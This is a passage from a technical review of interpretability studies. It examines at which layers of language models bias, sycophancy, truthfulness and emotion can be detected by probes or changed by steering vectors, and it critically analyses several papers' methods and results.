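| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63% (+3.7 to +7.2) | 62% (+3.9 to +6.6) | 32% (+2.6 to +3.8) |

In the first two models, steering did little for knowledge or reasoning. Llama 3.1 answered fewer than half of the LSAT questions correctly, so it had room to improve, but it gained at most 3 points. Many questions in the bias tests share the same right answer, "not enough information", so a single push towards that answer could correct several mistakes at once. No similar push would help a model recall unrelated science facts.

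The DeepSeek model is an exception, with gains on all three tests. It also started well below Llama 3.1, although both are 8-billion-parameter Llama models. DeepSeek trained it to reason at length, and its multiple-choice answers may have understated its knowledge. Steering could then have improved its answers without adding any knowledge. Cui and Chen don't test this, but a simple check would be to compare the gains on questions that the model answers correctly after reasoning with the gains on those it still gets wrong.

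Steering can lower scores on knowledge tests much more easily than it can raise them. With strengths of up to 32 allowed, Cui and Chen's sycophancy vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by 21 points on average, and by as much as 38 points in Llama 3.1. With a limit of 5, the average loss across the sycophancy and TruthfulQA vectors was still 9 points. Cui and Chen published layer-by-layer results for the tests of bias, morality and alignment, where steering usually worked best around layer 14 of 32, but not for the knowledge tests, so even the gains in the DeepSeek model don't show which layer is best for steering recall.

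## At what depth is bias found in different models?

Researchers using probes, patching and steering vectors have located bias at layers ranging from the first to the last. Most of that spread comes from how they searched, and none of these studies shows that bias sits at different depths in different models. The more convincing steering results concern social stereotypes in small models, and they point to layers slightly before the middle.

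### One test item for each kind of bias

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) tests for social stereotypes. One question says that a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting scheduled for the next morning, and asks who forgot about it. The right answer is that this cannot be determined, and a model that picks the 62-year-old is relying on a stereotype about age. Other questions supply the missing fact, so a model can't get full marks by always refusing to choose.

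The Political Compass Test measures political slant with 62 statements on economic and social matters, such as redistribution and censorship. A typical statement might be that the state should tax the rich more heavily to help the poor. There is no correct response, so a slant shows up only as a consistent lean over many statements.

Anchoring is a cognitive bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a disease's prevalence is more or less than 80 per cent, then asks for an estimate. A model shows anchoring if its estimate is higher than it would be if the prompt had used a low number.

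An unbiased model would answer "unknown" in the BBQ example, show no overall lean in the political test and give the same estimate with or without the anchor in the anchoring test. These are different behaviours, and there is no obvious reason for one layer to control all of them.

### Causal mediation in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced a way to find the components behind gender bias in a language model. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "he" or "she":

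```
y = P(he) / P(she)
```

For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", y rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

```
total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6
```

They then measured how much of this change passes through one component, called the mediator. A mediator can be an attention head or a neuron (a single number in the model's internal state).

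```
indirect effect = y(nurse prompt, mediator set to its "man" value) / y(nurse prompt) − 1
direct effect   = y(man prompt, mediator held at its "nurse" value) / y(nurse prompt) − 1
```

If setting one neuron to its "man" value raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. This is activation patching applied to a single component. The causal tracing of facts described earlier uses the same idea, so its main measure is also called an indirect effect.

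Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the effect, which *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 4 per cent of neurons. Some components amplified each other, while others worked largely independently. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is not linear. Larger models showed larger gender bias effects. The same patterns appeared in two other models that generate text from left to right and, less strongly, in three that fill in masked words.

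The comparison with "man" finds components that carry gender of any kind, including some that a model needs to continue "The man said that" with "he". Disabling these components could damage the model's grammar as well as reduce its stereotypes. Comparing "nurse" with another occupation, such as "carpenter", would come closer to isolating the stereotype.

In 2023, Chintam and colleagues used this approach to choose which components of an English language model to adapt. Others extended it from single neurons to whole layers, and from text to images.

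### Gender bias by layer in models that accept images

Zhao and colleagues tested eight vision-language models. They showed each model a photograph and asked whether it contained, for example, a male nurse, then asked the same question with "female". They then took the activations from the prompt that named the wrong gender and, one layer at a time, replaced them with a mixture in which 40 per cent came from the prompt that named the right gender. They divided the resulting change in the answer by the total effect of swapping the gender word.

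The table gives this share for four of the models, measured on a set of photographs labelled by occupation. The share can exceed 100 per cent when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

| Model | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Image layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | about 0% |
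| InstructBLIP 13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | about 0% |

The effect grows with depth in all four language models. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that LLaVA and InstructBLIP distribute it differently between image and language layers, but LLaVA's figures for the image layers are hard to accept. Its image encoder doesn't see the prompt, and the picture was the same under both prompts, so swapping the encoder's activations should change nothing, as in InstructBLIP. A constant 34 or 78 per cent at every image layer looks more like a measurement offset. Subtracting that constant removes much of the difference between the two designs. Layers 16 and 31 then contribute about 25 and 31 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and about 29 and 33 per cent in the 13B version.

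The position of the peak also varies. In a smaller check on LLaVA-1.5 7B, with 100 photographs and a weaker mixture, layer 0 contributed nothing, layer 16 contributed 97 per cent and layer 31 contributed 69 per cent. In InstructBLIP, language layers mattered more when the question named an occupation, and image layers mattered more when it didn't. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these patterns depend on the prompt and are not fixed by the architecture.

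They also tested whether the layers with the largest patching effects are good places to reduce bias. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, they weakened the MLP weights at six layers in turn and measured the change in a bias score that started at 0.326. The correlation between this change and the patching effect was only 0.33. Layer 16 had the second-largest patching effect of the six, but weakening it changed the score by just 0.003.

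By contrast, bias appeared to fall by 0.161 however much Zhao and colleagues weakened the last image layer. They suspect that the intervention never reached that layer. If so, something else must have caused the change, and may have affected the other measurements too. They also warn that a model with a damaged image encoder may simply answer "no" more often. With six layers and these problems, the experiment can't establish whether patching identifies good layers for reducing bias.

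### CogBias: the same four biases in Llama and Qwen

Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison between model families. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both have 80 layers, so a layer number means the same relative depth in each. Huang and colleagues use "cognitive bias" broadly and divide it into four groups:

- Judgment bias, in which extra information such as an anchor shifts an estimate.
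- Information-processing bias, in which the order of two answers decides which one the model prefers.
- Social bias, which they test with BBQ.
- Response bias, in which the model favours the first option in an opinion question.

Llama and Qwen both had a strong response bias, picking the first option about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Stereotyped answers were much rarer. On BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer, Llama correctly declined to choose 90 per cent of the time and Qwen 83 per cent.

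Some answers counted as judgment bias are reasonable. In one question, a marketing manager is asked how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The biased version adds that a competitor's similar line recently raised its market share by 25 per cent. A shift of more than 10 percentage points in the answer counts as bias, even though a competitor's success is a reasonable ground for optimism.

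Huang and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish prompts that encourage a bias from prompts that discourage it. They also built steering vectors from the same prompts and subtracted them at a few layers. The next table shows the layer where the probes were most accurate, and the layer and strength chosen for steering.

| Bias | Best probe layer, Llama | Best probe layer, Qwen | Steering, Llama | Steering, Qwen | Average fall in bias score |
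|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 40 | 40 | Layer 15, α = 2.6 | Layer 0, α = 3.0 | 27.9% |
| Information processing | 28 | 40 | Layer 10, α = 3.0 | Layer 0, α = 3.0 | 28.4% |
| Social | 2 | 79 | Layer 15, α = 1.7 | Layer 10, α = 0.4 | 29.7% |
| Response | 40 | 79 | Layer 15, α = 1.6 | Layer 10, α = 0.3 | 26.0% |

Taken at face value, social bias is easiest to detect with probes near the start of Llama (a fractional depth of 0.03) and at the end of Qwen (1.00), but steering works best near the start of both (0.19 and 0.13). Judgment bias is easiest to detect at the middle layer of both models, but steering works best at 0.19 in Llama and 0 in Qwen. Huang and colleagues infer that judgment and information-processing biases need strong steering at early layers, while social and response biases need only gentle steering at middle layers. However, the best layers for steering social bias,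 15 in Llama and 10 in Qwen, are also early in an 80-layer model.

### What the probes detected

Huang and colleagues concluded that their first probes were detecting an instruction in the prompts, not bias. The neutral prompts began with an instruction to think carefully and consider only objective facts, while the biased prompts contained only the question and its bias trigger. The probes told the two apart with more than 99 per cent accuracy even at layer 0, and reached 100 per cent at layer 40 for all 30 types of judgment bias, although these types have little in common.

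The probes read the state at the last token of the prompt. If that token is the same in both prompts, so is its embedding, and the probes can distinguish the prompts only by what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. One layer of attention was apparently enough to show whether the prompt contained an extra instruction.

In the second version, both prompts contained guidance in the same format. For social bias, the guidance was either that demographic information often provides useful cues about people or that it doesn't reliably predict how they behave. This removes the most obvious difference between the prompts, but the probe can still succeed by detecting which sentence was in the prompt. Its label is based on that guidance, not on whether the model then gave a biased answer.

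The results suggest that the problem remained. For judgment bias, accuracy averaged 99.8 per cent over all 80 layers in both models, so even the worst layer must have scored above 85 per cent. Huang and colleagues had treated near-perfect accuracy at early layers as a sign that a probe is reading surface wording. By that standard, the peak of 98.6 per cent at layer 2 in Llama is a warning sign. The social probes averaged about 94 per cent across layers in both models, so their peaks are only 5 or 6 points above that average. Where many layers score close to 100 per cent, the one listed as best may be barely better than the others.

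Another experiment followed the probes' output while the models wrote their answers. In Llama, the response-bias probe had reached 100 per cent on the prompts but could barely distinguish the two conditions during the answer, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The social-bias probe scored 1.00 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen, so it tracked something that lasted through the answer, though this could still be the guidance.

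Two changes would make the probes more informative. An experimenter could train them on one wording of the guidance and test them on another, to see whether they depend on particular phrases. The experimenter could also give every prompt the same guidance and label each prompt by whether the model's answer was biased.

### Why the directions in Llama and Qwen look unrelated

A probe trained on one model failed on the other, with an average accuracy of 49.7 per cent. The two models' steering vectors were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that each model represents bias in its own way.

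These results would probably be the same however similar the two models were. Training starts from random weights, so the 500th number in Llama's residual stream has no particular relation to the 500th number in Qwen's. Both streams are 8,192 numbers wide, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.011 in either direction:

```
typical cosine = 1 / √8192 ≈ 0.011
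```

The measured value is therefore about what we would expect from two unrelated coordinate systems. A fairer test would run both models on the same texts, learn a mapping between their activations, and apply the probe through that mapping. Without such a mapping, the probe's failure to transfer is no evidence about the depth of bias in either model and only weak evidence about how similar their representations are.

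### What the steering search could find

Huang and colleagues chose the steering layers from only three candidates per model: 5, 10 and 15 in Llama, and 0, 5 and 10 in Qwen. The best layer for judgment bias appears to differ between the models (15 in Llama, 0 in Qwen), but they didn't test layer 15 in Qwen or layer 0 in Llama. Seven of the eight chosen layers are the lowest or highest tested in their model, so a wider search might have changed most of these choices. Three of the eight chosen steering strengths are also the maximum tested, α = 3.

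These candidates came from a coarser search, which tested every tenth layer from 0 to 70 with strengths from −10 to 10. In that search, each model's best layer was the same for all four kinds of bias, layer 10 in Llama and layer 0 in Qwen.

The coarse search also reduced the bias score to exactly zero in every case, at strengths (α) of 3 to 8. This is suspicious because the score is the share of answers that are biased, so a model that writes nonsense will probably score zero as well. Huang and colleagues checked for damage with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, and report that accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 6.7 per cent at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1 and above. This can't be true of every model and layer, because Qwen later answered 60 per cent correctly at α = 2.2, but the zero bias scores came at higher strengths than that.

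Huang and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 and tried the same values of α at each layer. The residual stream is usually shorter in early layers, so steering probably changed it by a larger proportion there. This would favour early layers regardless of where the bias was.

The most serious problem comes from the control experiments. At α = 1.5, Huang and colleagues compared their vectors with 100 random vectors of the same length. The change in the bias score was:

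| Bias | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences between the learned and random vectors was statistically significant, and the random vectors did better in three of them. Huang and colleagues report that the learned vectors did consistently better, by 1.6 per cent overall, but their average advantage in the table is only 0.7 percentage points.

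The vectors also reduced kinds of bias they were not built for. A vector built for the bias under test lowered the score by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.13 for a vector built for one of the other three.

Almost any push of this size seems to reduce the bias score, so the chosen layer doesn't show where a bias sits. It may only be a layer where a push changes the model's biased answers before it ruins the simple ones. The difference between Llama and Qwen could then reflect how well each model withstands a push in its first layers. The controls also weaken the argument that the models share a functional organisation, which rests on a correlation of 0.62 between their bias scores across settings. If any push lowers the score and a stronger push lowers it further, the scores of two models will fall together as α rises, even if the models have nothing else in common.

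Bias may still sit at different depths in the two models. Behavioural evidence, which doesn't depend on the choice of layer, also suggests that the four biases differ. An instruction to avoid bias made response bias much weaker, improving a measure of position independence by 40.5 points, but lowered accuracy on the judgment questions by 4.4 points.

### The capability costs belong to smaller doses

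In its abstract, *CogBias* reports a 26 to 32 per cent reduction in bias with negligible loss of capability in Llama. The reductions come from steering strengths (α) of 1.6 to 3.0, but the capability tests on Llama used α = 0.1.

| Bias | Llama: setting | Fall in bias score | Capability change | Qwen: setting | Fall in bias score | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Layer 15, α = 0.1 | 0.062 | +0.1 | Layer 0, α = 2.2 | 0.135 | −19.0 |
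| Information processing | Layer 10, α = 0.1 | 0.047 | +0.3 | Layer 0, α = 1.8 | 0.128 | −10.8 |
| Social | Layer 15, α = 0.1 | 0.087 | −0.9 | Layer 10, α = 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.3 |
| Response | Layer 15, α = 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.0 | Layer 10, α = 0.1 | 0.151 | −1.1 |

Capability changes are in percentage points, averaged over 25 benchmarks. At the dose that left Llama's capabilities intact, the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The benchmarks don't show how much the stronger doses would have reduced capabilities.

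In Qwen, steering against judgment bias greatly reduced performance, with accuracy on one medical test falling by 50.5 points. The dose was 22 times as high as for social bias and was applied at a different layer, so we can't tell whether the kind of bias, the dose or the layer caused the drop. The averages are also rough, because some benchmarks didn't work properly. Without steering, Llama scored 0.5 per cent on Winogrande and 3 per cent on PIQA, two tests on which guessing should give about 50 per cent.

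### Stereotypes in Mistral 7B

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) searched Mistral 7B much more thoroughly. At each layer, they measured how well a simple classifier could tell apart the activations produced by contrasting prompts. They then steered at each layer and measured accuracy on BBQ validation questions. Both measures rose at layer 13, so they steered at layers 13 and 14 (relative depths 0.42 and 0.45). Raj's rule also gave layer 13 for most behaviours in Mistral, and Cui and Chen's bias vectors usually worked best around layer 14 in 32-layer models.

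Steering raised average accuracy on eight kinds of stereotype from 52.1 to 65.0 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.7 to 46.8 per cent with steering, to 34.4 with a debiasing prompt and to 27.3 with fine-tuning. The gain from steering was largest for age (40.5 to 67.3 per cent) and smallest for religion (51.2 to 58.0), where a prompt did better (65.7). Steering also worsened the score for religion on StereoSet, in which a model chooses between stereotypical and other continuations.

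Average accuracy on BBQ can rise simply because the model answers "cannot be determined" more often. In a test where half the questions lack the necessary information and half supply it, steering could raise accuracy on the first half from 30 to 80 per cent and lower it on the second from 75 to 50. The average would still rise from 52.5 to 65 per cent, though the model would be more cautious and worse at using the facts it was given. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether layer 13 controls stereotyping or how readily the model chooses an answer.

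Siddique and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using an average of nine vectors for different stereotypes.

| Model | BBQ, unsteered | BBQ, individual vectors | BBQ, averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.7% | 86.1% | 86.9% |

The averaged vector did better than the individual vectors in all three models, which suggests the individual vectors share a useful component. That component could be a general tendency not to stereotype, or a general reluctance to choose. Siddique and colleagues used only middle layers for this experiment, because vectors for related stereotypes, such as those about gender and sexuality, were most alike there. This is a reasonable way to narrow the search, but it doesn't show that the best steering layer is the same in all three models. The small gain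 in Qwen is also weak evidence about where its bias is located, since the model had few errors to correct.

### Political slant in DeepSeek and Mistral

*Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) steered political slant in DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B. Before steering, the two models leaned in opposite directions when answering in Urdu. Mistral scored 2.5 on the economic axis and 1.23 on the social axis, while DeepSeek scored −1.0 and −1.23. Steering moved both economic scores to 0 and the social scores to 0.5 and 0.2.

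Nadeem and colleagues tested only layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 because they had found the strongest ideological signals in the middle of the models. With a separate vector for each layer, economic slant fell most at layer 16, by about 30 per cent. The published curve for social slant shows a fall of about 50 per cent at every layer, but it comes from an ensemble that adds one averaged vector at all five layers at once. Because this method has no single layer to vary, a flat curve is expected and doesn't show that all five layers work equally well.

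The evidence for layer 16 depends on a crude measure, which counts keywords from two lists:

```
slant = (keywords from one side − keywords from the other) / all keywords found
```

A reply whose only keyword is "growth" gets the maximum score for a right-wing economic slant. A reply with both "growth" and "regulation" scores zero, as does one with no keywords. A steering vector that makes answers vaguer would therefore appear to reduce slant. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keywords miss subtler forms of bias, and that they chose the layers and the steering strength by hand.

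### Searches that don't overlap

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used BBQ to test implicit bias and ToxiGen, which asks models to agree or disagree with toxic statements about social groups, to test explicit bias. Even the successful interventions had an effectiveness below 20 per cent, perhaps because these models did well without steering.

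The best method depended on the model. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effect on bias by its side effects on other behaviours, so a higher score is better. CAA scored 4.14 in Llama but −0.41 in Gemma and −0.05 in Qwen. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which steers at a series of layers, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 1.40 in Llama, 7.05 in Gemma and 8.70 in Qwen. In a study that used only one of these methods, which models appeared easy to steer would therefore depend heavily on the method chosen.

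The chosen layer also means something different in each method. CAA takes a vector from one layer and adds it at that same layer. Difference-in-means (DIM), as Siu and colleagues call it, takes a direction from one layer and removes it from the stream at every layer. The best layer for DIM is therefore the one that gives the most useful direction, which may not be the best layer at which to intervene.

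All five methods searched only from 25 to 80 per cent of the model's depth. The next table compares that range with the others.

| Study | Model | Bias | Depths searched for steering | Best depth found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Four kinds | Three layers, 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.13 or 0.19 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | Four kinds | Three layers, 0 to 0.13 | 0 or 0.13 |
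| Siddique and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Stereotypes | Every layer | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Nadeem and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, Mistral 7B | Political slant | Five layers, about 0.25 to 0.8 | About 0.5 (economic) |
| Siu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Stereotypes, toxic statements | About 0.25 to 0.8 | – |

Huang and colleagues' final search stopped at a shallower depth than where Siu and colleagues' search began, so neither could have found a layer in the other's range. So the early layers in the first two rows and the middle layers in the next two aren't evidence that large and small models differ, or that Llama and Qwen differ from Mistral.

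Steering a Llama model and a Qwen model at every layer, with the same BBQ questions and equal relative doses, would be more informative than any of these comparisons. The experiment would also need random vectors at each layer as controls. Repeating it with political and anchoring questions would show whether social, political and anchoring bias have different best layers within one model.

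## Why can the layer that reveals a behaviour differ from the layer that controls it?

How well a probe detects a behaviour at a given layer depends on the activations that earlier layers have produced. The effect of a steering vector at that layer also depends on what later layers do with it. The best layer for probing can therefore differ from the best layer for steering. For sycophancy, the preference for the user's answer became visible a few layers after the best steering layer. For social bias in Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe was at layer 2 and the chosen steering layer was 15.

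### The first-order effect of a steering vector

Let D be the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the opposite answer. The layers after ℓ turn the state x(ℓ) into D. For a small enough push, D changes almost in a straight line:

```
change in D ≈ α · ( v(ℓ) · g(ℓ) )
g(ℓ) = ∂D / ∂x(ℓ)
```

The gradient g(ℓ) has one entry for each number in the residual stream, and each entry gives how fast D rises as that number rises. If the steering vector is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the dot product is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, so adding that vector doesn't change the answer, however well it separates the two kinds of text. When the experimenter steers several token positions, each has its own dot product and the effects add up.

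The same formula can be written with the relative dose η and the length of the stream r(ℓ):

```
change in D ≈ η · r(ℓ) · |g(ℓ)| · cos θ
```

where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the gradient. Measures of separation such as d′ don't include g at all, which is one reason why d′ can shortlist good layers but doesn't always find the best one.

Several directions at one layer can also predict a property equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted Llama 3.1 8B's medical errors into three kinds, using either trained probes or contrastive vectors. The two sets of vectors pointed in different directions but had almost the same accuracy, 51.2 and 51.5 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for random vectors. An experimenter therefore can't use accuracy alone to choose which vectors to add to the model's activations.

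Activation patching does depend on the gradient, because its first-order effect is g(ℓ) multiplied by the difference between the pasted state and the original one. But that difference includes everything that differs between the two runs, not only the behaviour under study.

### A three-layer example

The numbers in this example are invented. At the answer position, the stream holds two numbers, (a, b), and D is the value of b after the last layer.

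- Layer 0 brings in a faint trace of the user's opinion and stores it in a.
- Layer 1 removes three-quarters of a, then adds a clearer trace of the opinion to it.
- Layer 2 adds twice the incoming a to b. It also adds another copy of the opinion to a, too late for anything to use.

After layer 1, raising a by 1 raises the final b by 2, so the gradient is (2, 1). After layer 0, the same increase raises the final b by only 0.5, because layer 1 shrinks it to 0.25. After layer 2, only changes to b affect the final b. The last column assumes that the stream vector has the same length at every layer, so a steering vector of length 1 is always the same dose relative to the stream.

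| Layer | Difference between class averages | Spread within a class | d′ | Gradient | Change in D for a vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (8, 6) | 3.3 | 3.0 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |

A probe reads the opinion best at layer 2, but steering works best at layer 1, where its effect is more than three times as large as at layer 2. Most of the steering vector at layer 2 lies along *a*, which no longer affects the answer.

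Adding the full CAA vectors at α = 1 would hide this difference. D would change by 6 at both layers, because the vector at layer 2 is more than three times as long.

### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line estimate leaves out a term that grows with the square of α:

```
change in D ≈ α · ( v · g ) + ½ · α² · ( vᵀ H v )
```

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D. If v · g is 0.4 and vᵀHv is −0.4, the estimated effect is 0.2 at α = 1 and zero at α = 2, where the first term alone would give 0.8. At larger doses, the second-order estimate also fails, because normalisation limits how far the later layers can respond.

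Later layers can also undo the change. The gradient accounts for this when a layer removes a fixed share of the change, as layer 1 does in the example, but not when the correction starts only after the change passes some threshold.

*Stories in Space* (2026) may show such a correction. Steering along a probe's direction at one layer, chosen because the probes worked well there, didn't change the model's behaviour. The change was visible in probe readings at the next few layers, then disappeared. When the experimenters steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. The paper attributes this to self-repair. However, each layer's probe reads a different direction, so the later probes may have missed a vector that was still present. Steering more layers also increases the total amount of steering, which might explain why the effect lasted.

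### The usual explanation for the middle-layer peak

Many researchers think steering works well in middle layers because the model has already formed the concept and enough layers remain to turn it into behaviour. If the concept has not yet formed, the steering vector will contain little of it. In the first-order formula, a vector from an early layer points in a poor direction, while the gradient at a late layer mainly reflects particular output words.

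Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. They steered each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B with a vector 0.12 times as long as the residual stream, and a separate model scored the emotion in the output text. Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. It worked best at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

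These layers are close to the 17 to 19 that Raj found in Qwen2.5 7B, the text model that Qwen2.5-Omni derives from. Wang, Dang and colleagues kept the relative dose constant, so uneven doses now look less likely to explain Qwen2.5's late steering layers.

The best layers for reading and steering differed in all three models (fractional depths in brackets):

| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering |
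|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

Wang, Dang and colleagues call the range of steering depths, 0.48 to 0.74, an architectural invariant. Three models are too few to support that claim, since three depths picked at random would fall within a range that narrow about one time in six.

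Their headline result is that steering in the middle of Qwen is 26 times as effective as steering at the best reading layer, but this compares four steered layers with one. When only one layer was steered in each case, the effect on joy was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The gap in depth is also less striking than it looks, because the probe had reached 95 per cent of its peak accuracy by layer 20. An experimenter who chose the earliest layer with a nearly optimal probe would have steered in the right place.

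They turned the usual explanation into a formula:

```
steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)
```

The thresholds θ and τ set how readable the concept must be and how many layers must remain. The researchers fitted both separately to each model's steering peak. The formula then matched the best layer exactly in Qwen and missed it by one layer in Phi-4, but a formula with two adjustable thresholds can easily reproduce a single peak.

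Even after fitting, the formula predicted layer 10 for MiniCPM, nine layers before the best single layer. This error is evidence against the formula, though perhaps only weak evidence. Steering four of MiniCPM's layers for joy had no detectable effect, so the measured best layer may mostly reflect noise.

Speech models give mixed results too. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) ranked layers by how well probes could read a speaker's sex or age and by how much steering improved the model. For sex in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, probes worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the two rankings had a correlation of zero. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, probes worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64.

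### Reading and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used truthfulness, with questions from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, with restaurant and other reviews from Yelp. At each layer they built a series of directions:

```
w(λ) ∝ ( Σ + λI )⁻¹ · Δμ
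```

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, which has the same direction as the CAA vector but may differ in length. Σ describes how much examples vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids this variation, which suits a probe. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength until each direction changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

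At the main layers (14 in Llama and Qwen, 21 in Gemma), the best probe was never the best steering direction. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ. In Gemma, Δμ steered both behaviours although its AUROCs as a probe were only 0.60 and 0.63.

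For sentiment, directions between the two ends steered 27 to 56 per cent better than Δμ. When the probes and the steering used the same texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested a first-order prediction that only the part of a direction lying along Δμ affects the answer. The prediction matched the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but was less reliable for the size of the effect. For truthfulness in Gemma, the best probe direction was predicted to have about a third of the effect of Δμ, but it had nearly two-thirds.

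They then repeated the measurements at ten layers. The next table shows the probe score for truthfulness, followed by the steering effect of Δμ on each behaviour. Each cell gives the values for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order.

| Layer in Llama and Qwen / Gemma | Probe, truthfulness | Steering, truthfulness | Steering, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 6 | 0.89, 0.87, 0.82 | −0.02, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.00 |
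| 10 / 15 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.36, 0.25 |
| 14 / 21 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.59, 0.73 |
| 16 / 24 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.19, 0.56, 0.38 | 1.11, 0.67, 0.97 |
| 20 / 30 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.07, 0.12, 0.05 | 1.10, 1.04, 0.77 |
| 28 / 42 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.14, 0.03 | 1.14, 1.36, 0.56 |

From three-eighths of the depth upward, the probe score varied by at most 0.04 across layers for any model and behaviour. The effect of steering for truthfulness varied far more. It peaked at layer 10 in Llama, 14 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma, and almost disappeared at the late layers of Llama and Gemma, where probes still worked nearly as well as anywhere.

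Each layer had its own fixed limit on side effects. In Llama's truthfulness test, the limit was 0.0004 at layer 4 and 0.0062 at layer 28. The late-layer vectors were allowed to disturb the model more but still had less effect on truthfulness, which strengthens the evidence that steering at late layers works poorly for this behaviour.

Sentiment doesn't fit the usual explanation. Its steering effect stayed high in Llama's late layers and was largest at the last layer tested in Qwen. This may be because the test measured whether the next word after "Overall, the experience was" would be positive, such as "great", or negative, such as "terrible". A late vector can raise the scores of positive words directly. Favouring a few words can't improve truthfulness results as easily, because that test compared the probabilities of whole answers.

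### Why a late layer can be best for a single word

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering towards a particular word also worked better at late layers. Billa used prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", averaged the activations for prompts with a chosen answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the activations for those other prompts.

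In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, steering worked only at late layers. A small neural network trained on layer 15 could recover most of the answers, but the logit lens recovered none of them at that layer, and steering there had no effect. Steering tended to work better at layers where the logit lens was more accurate, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of question. After allowing for depth, the pooled correlation was still 0.51.

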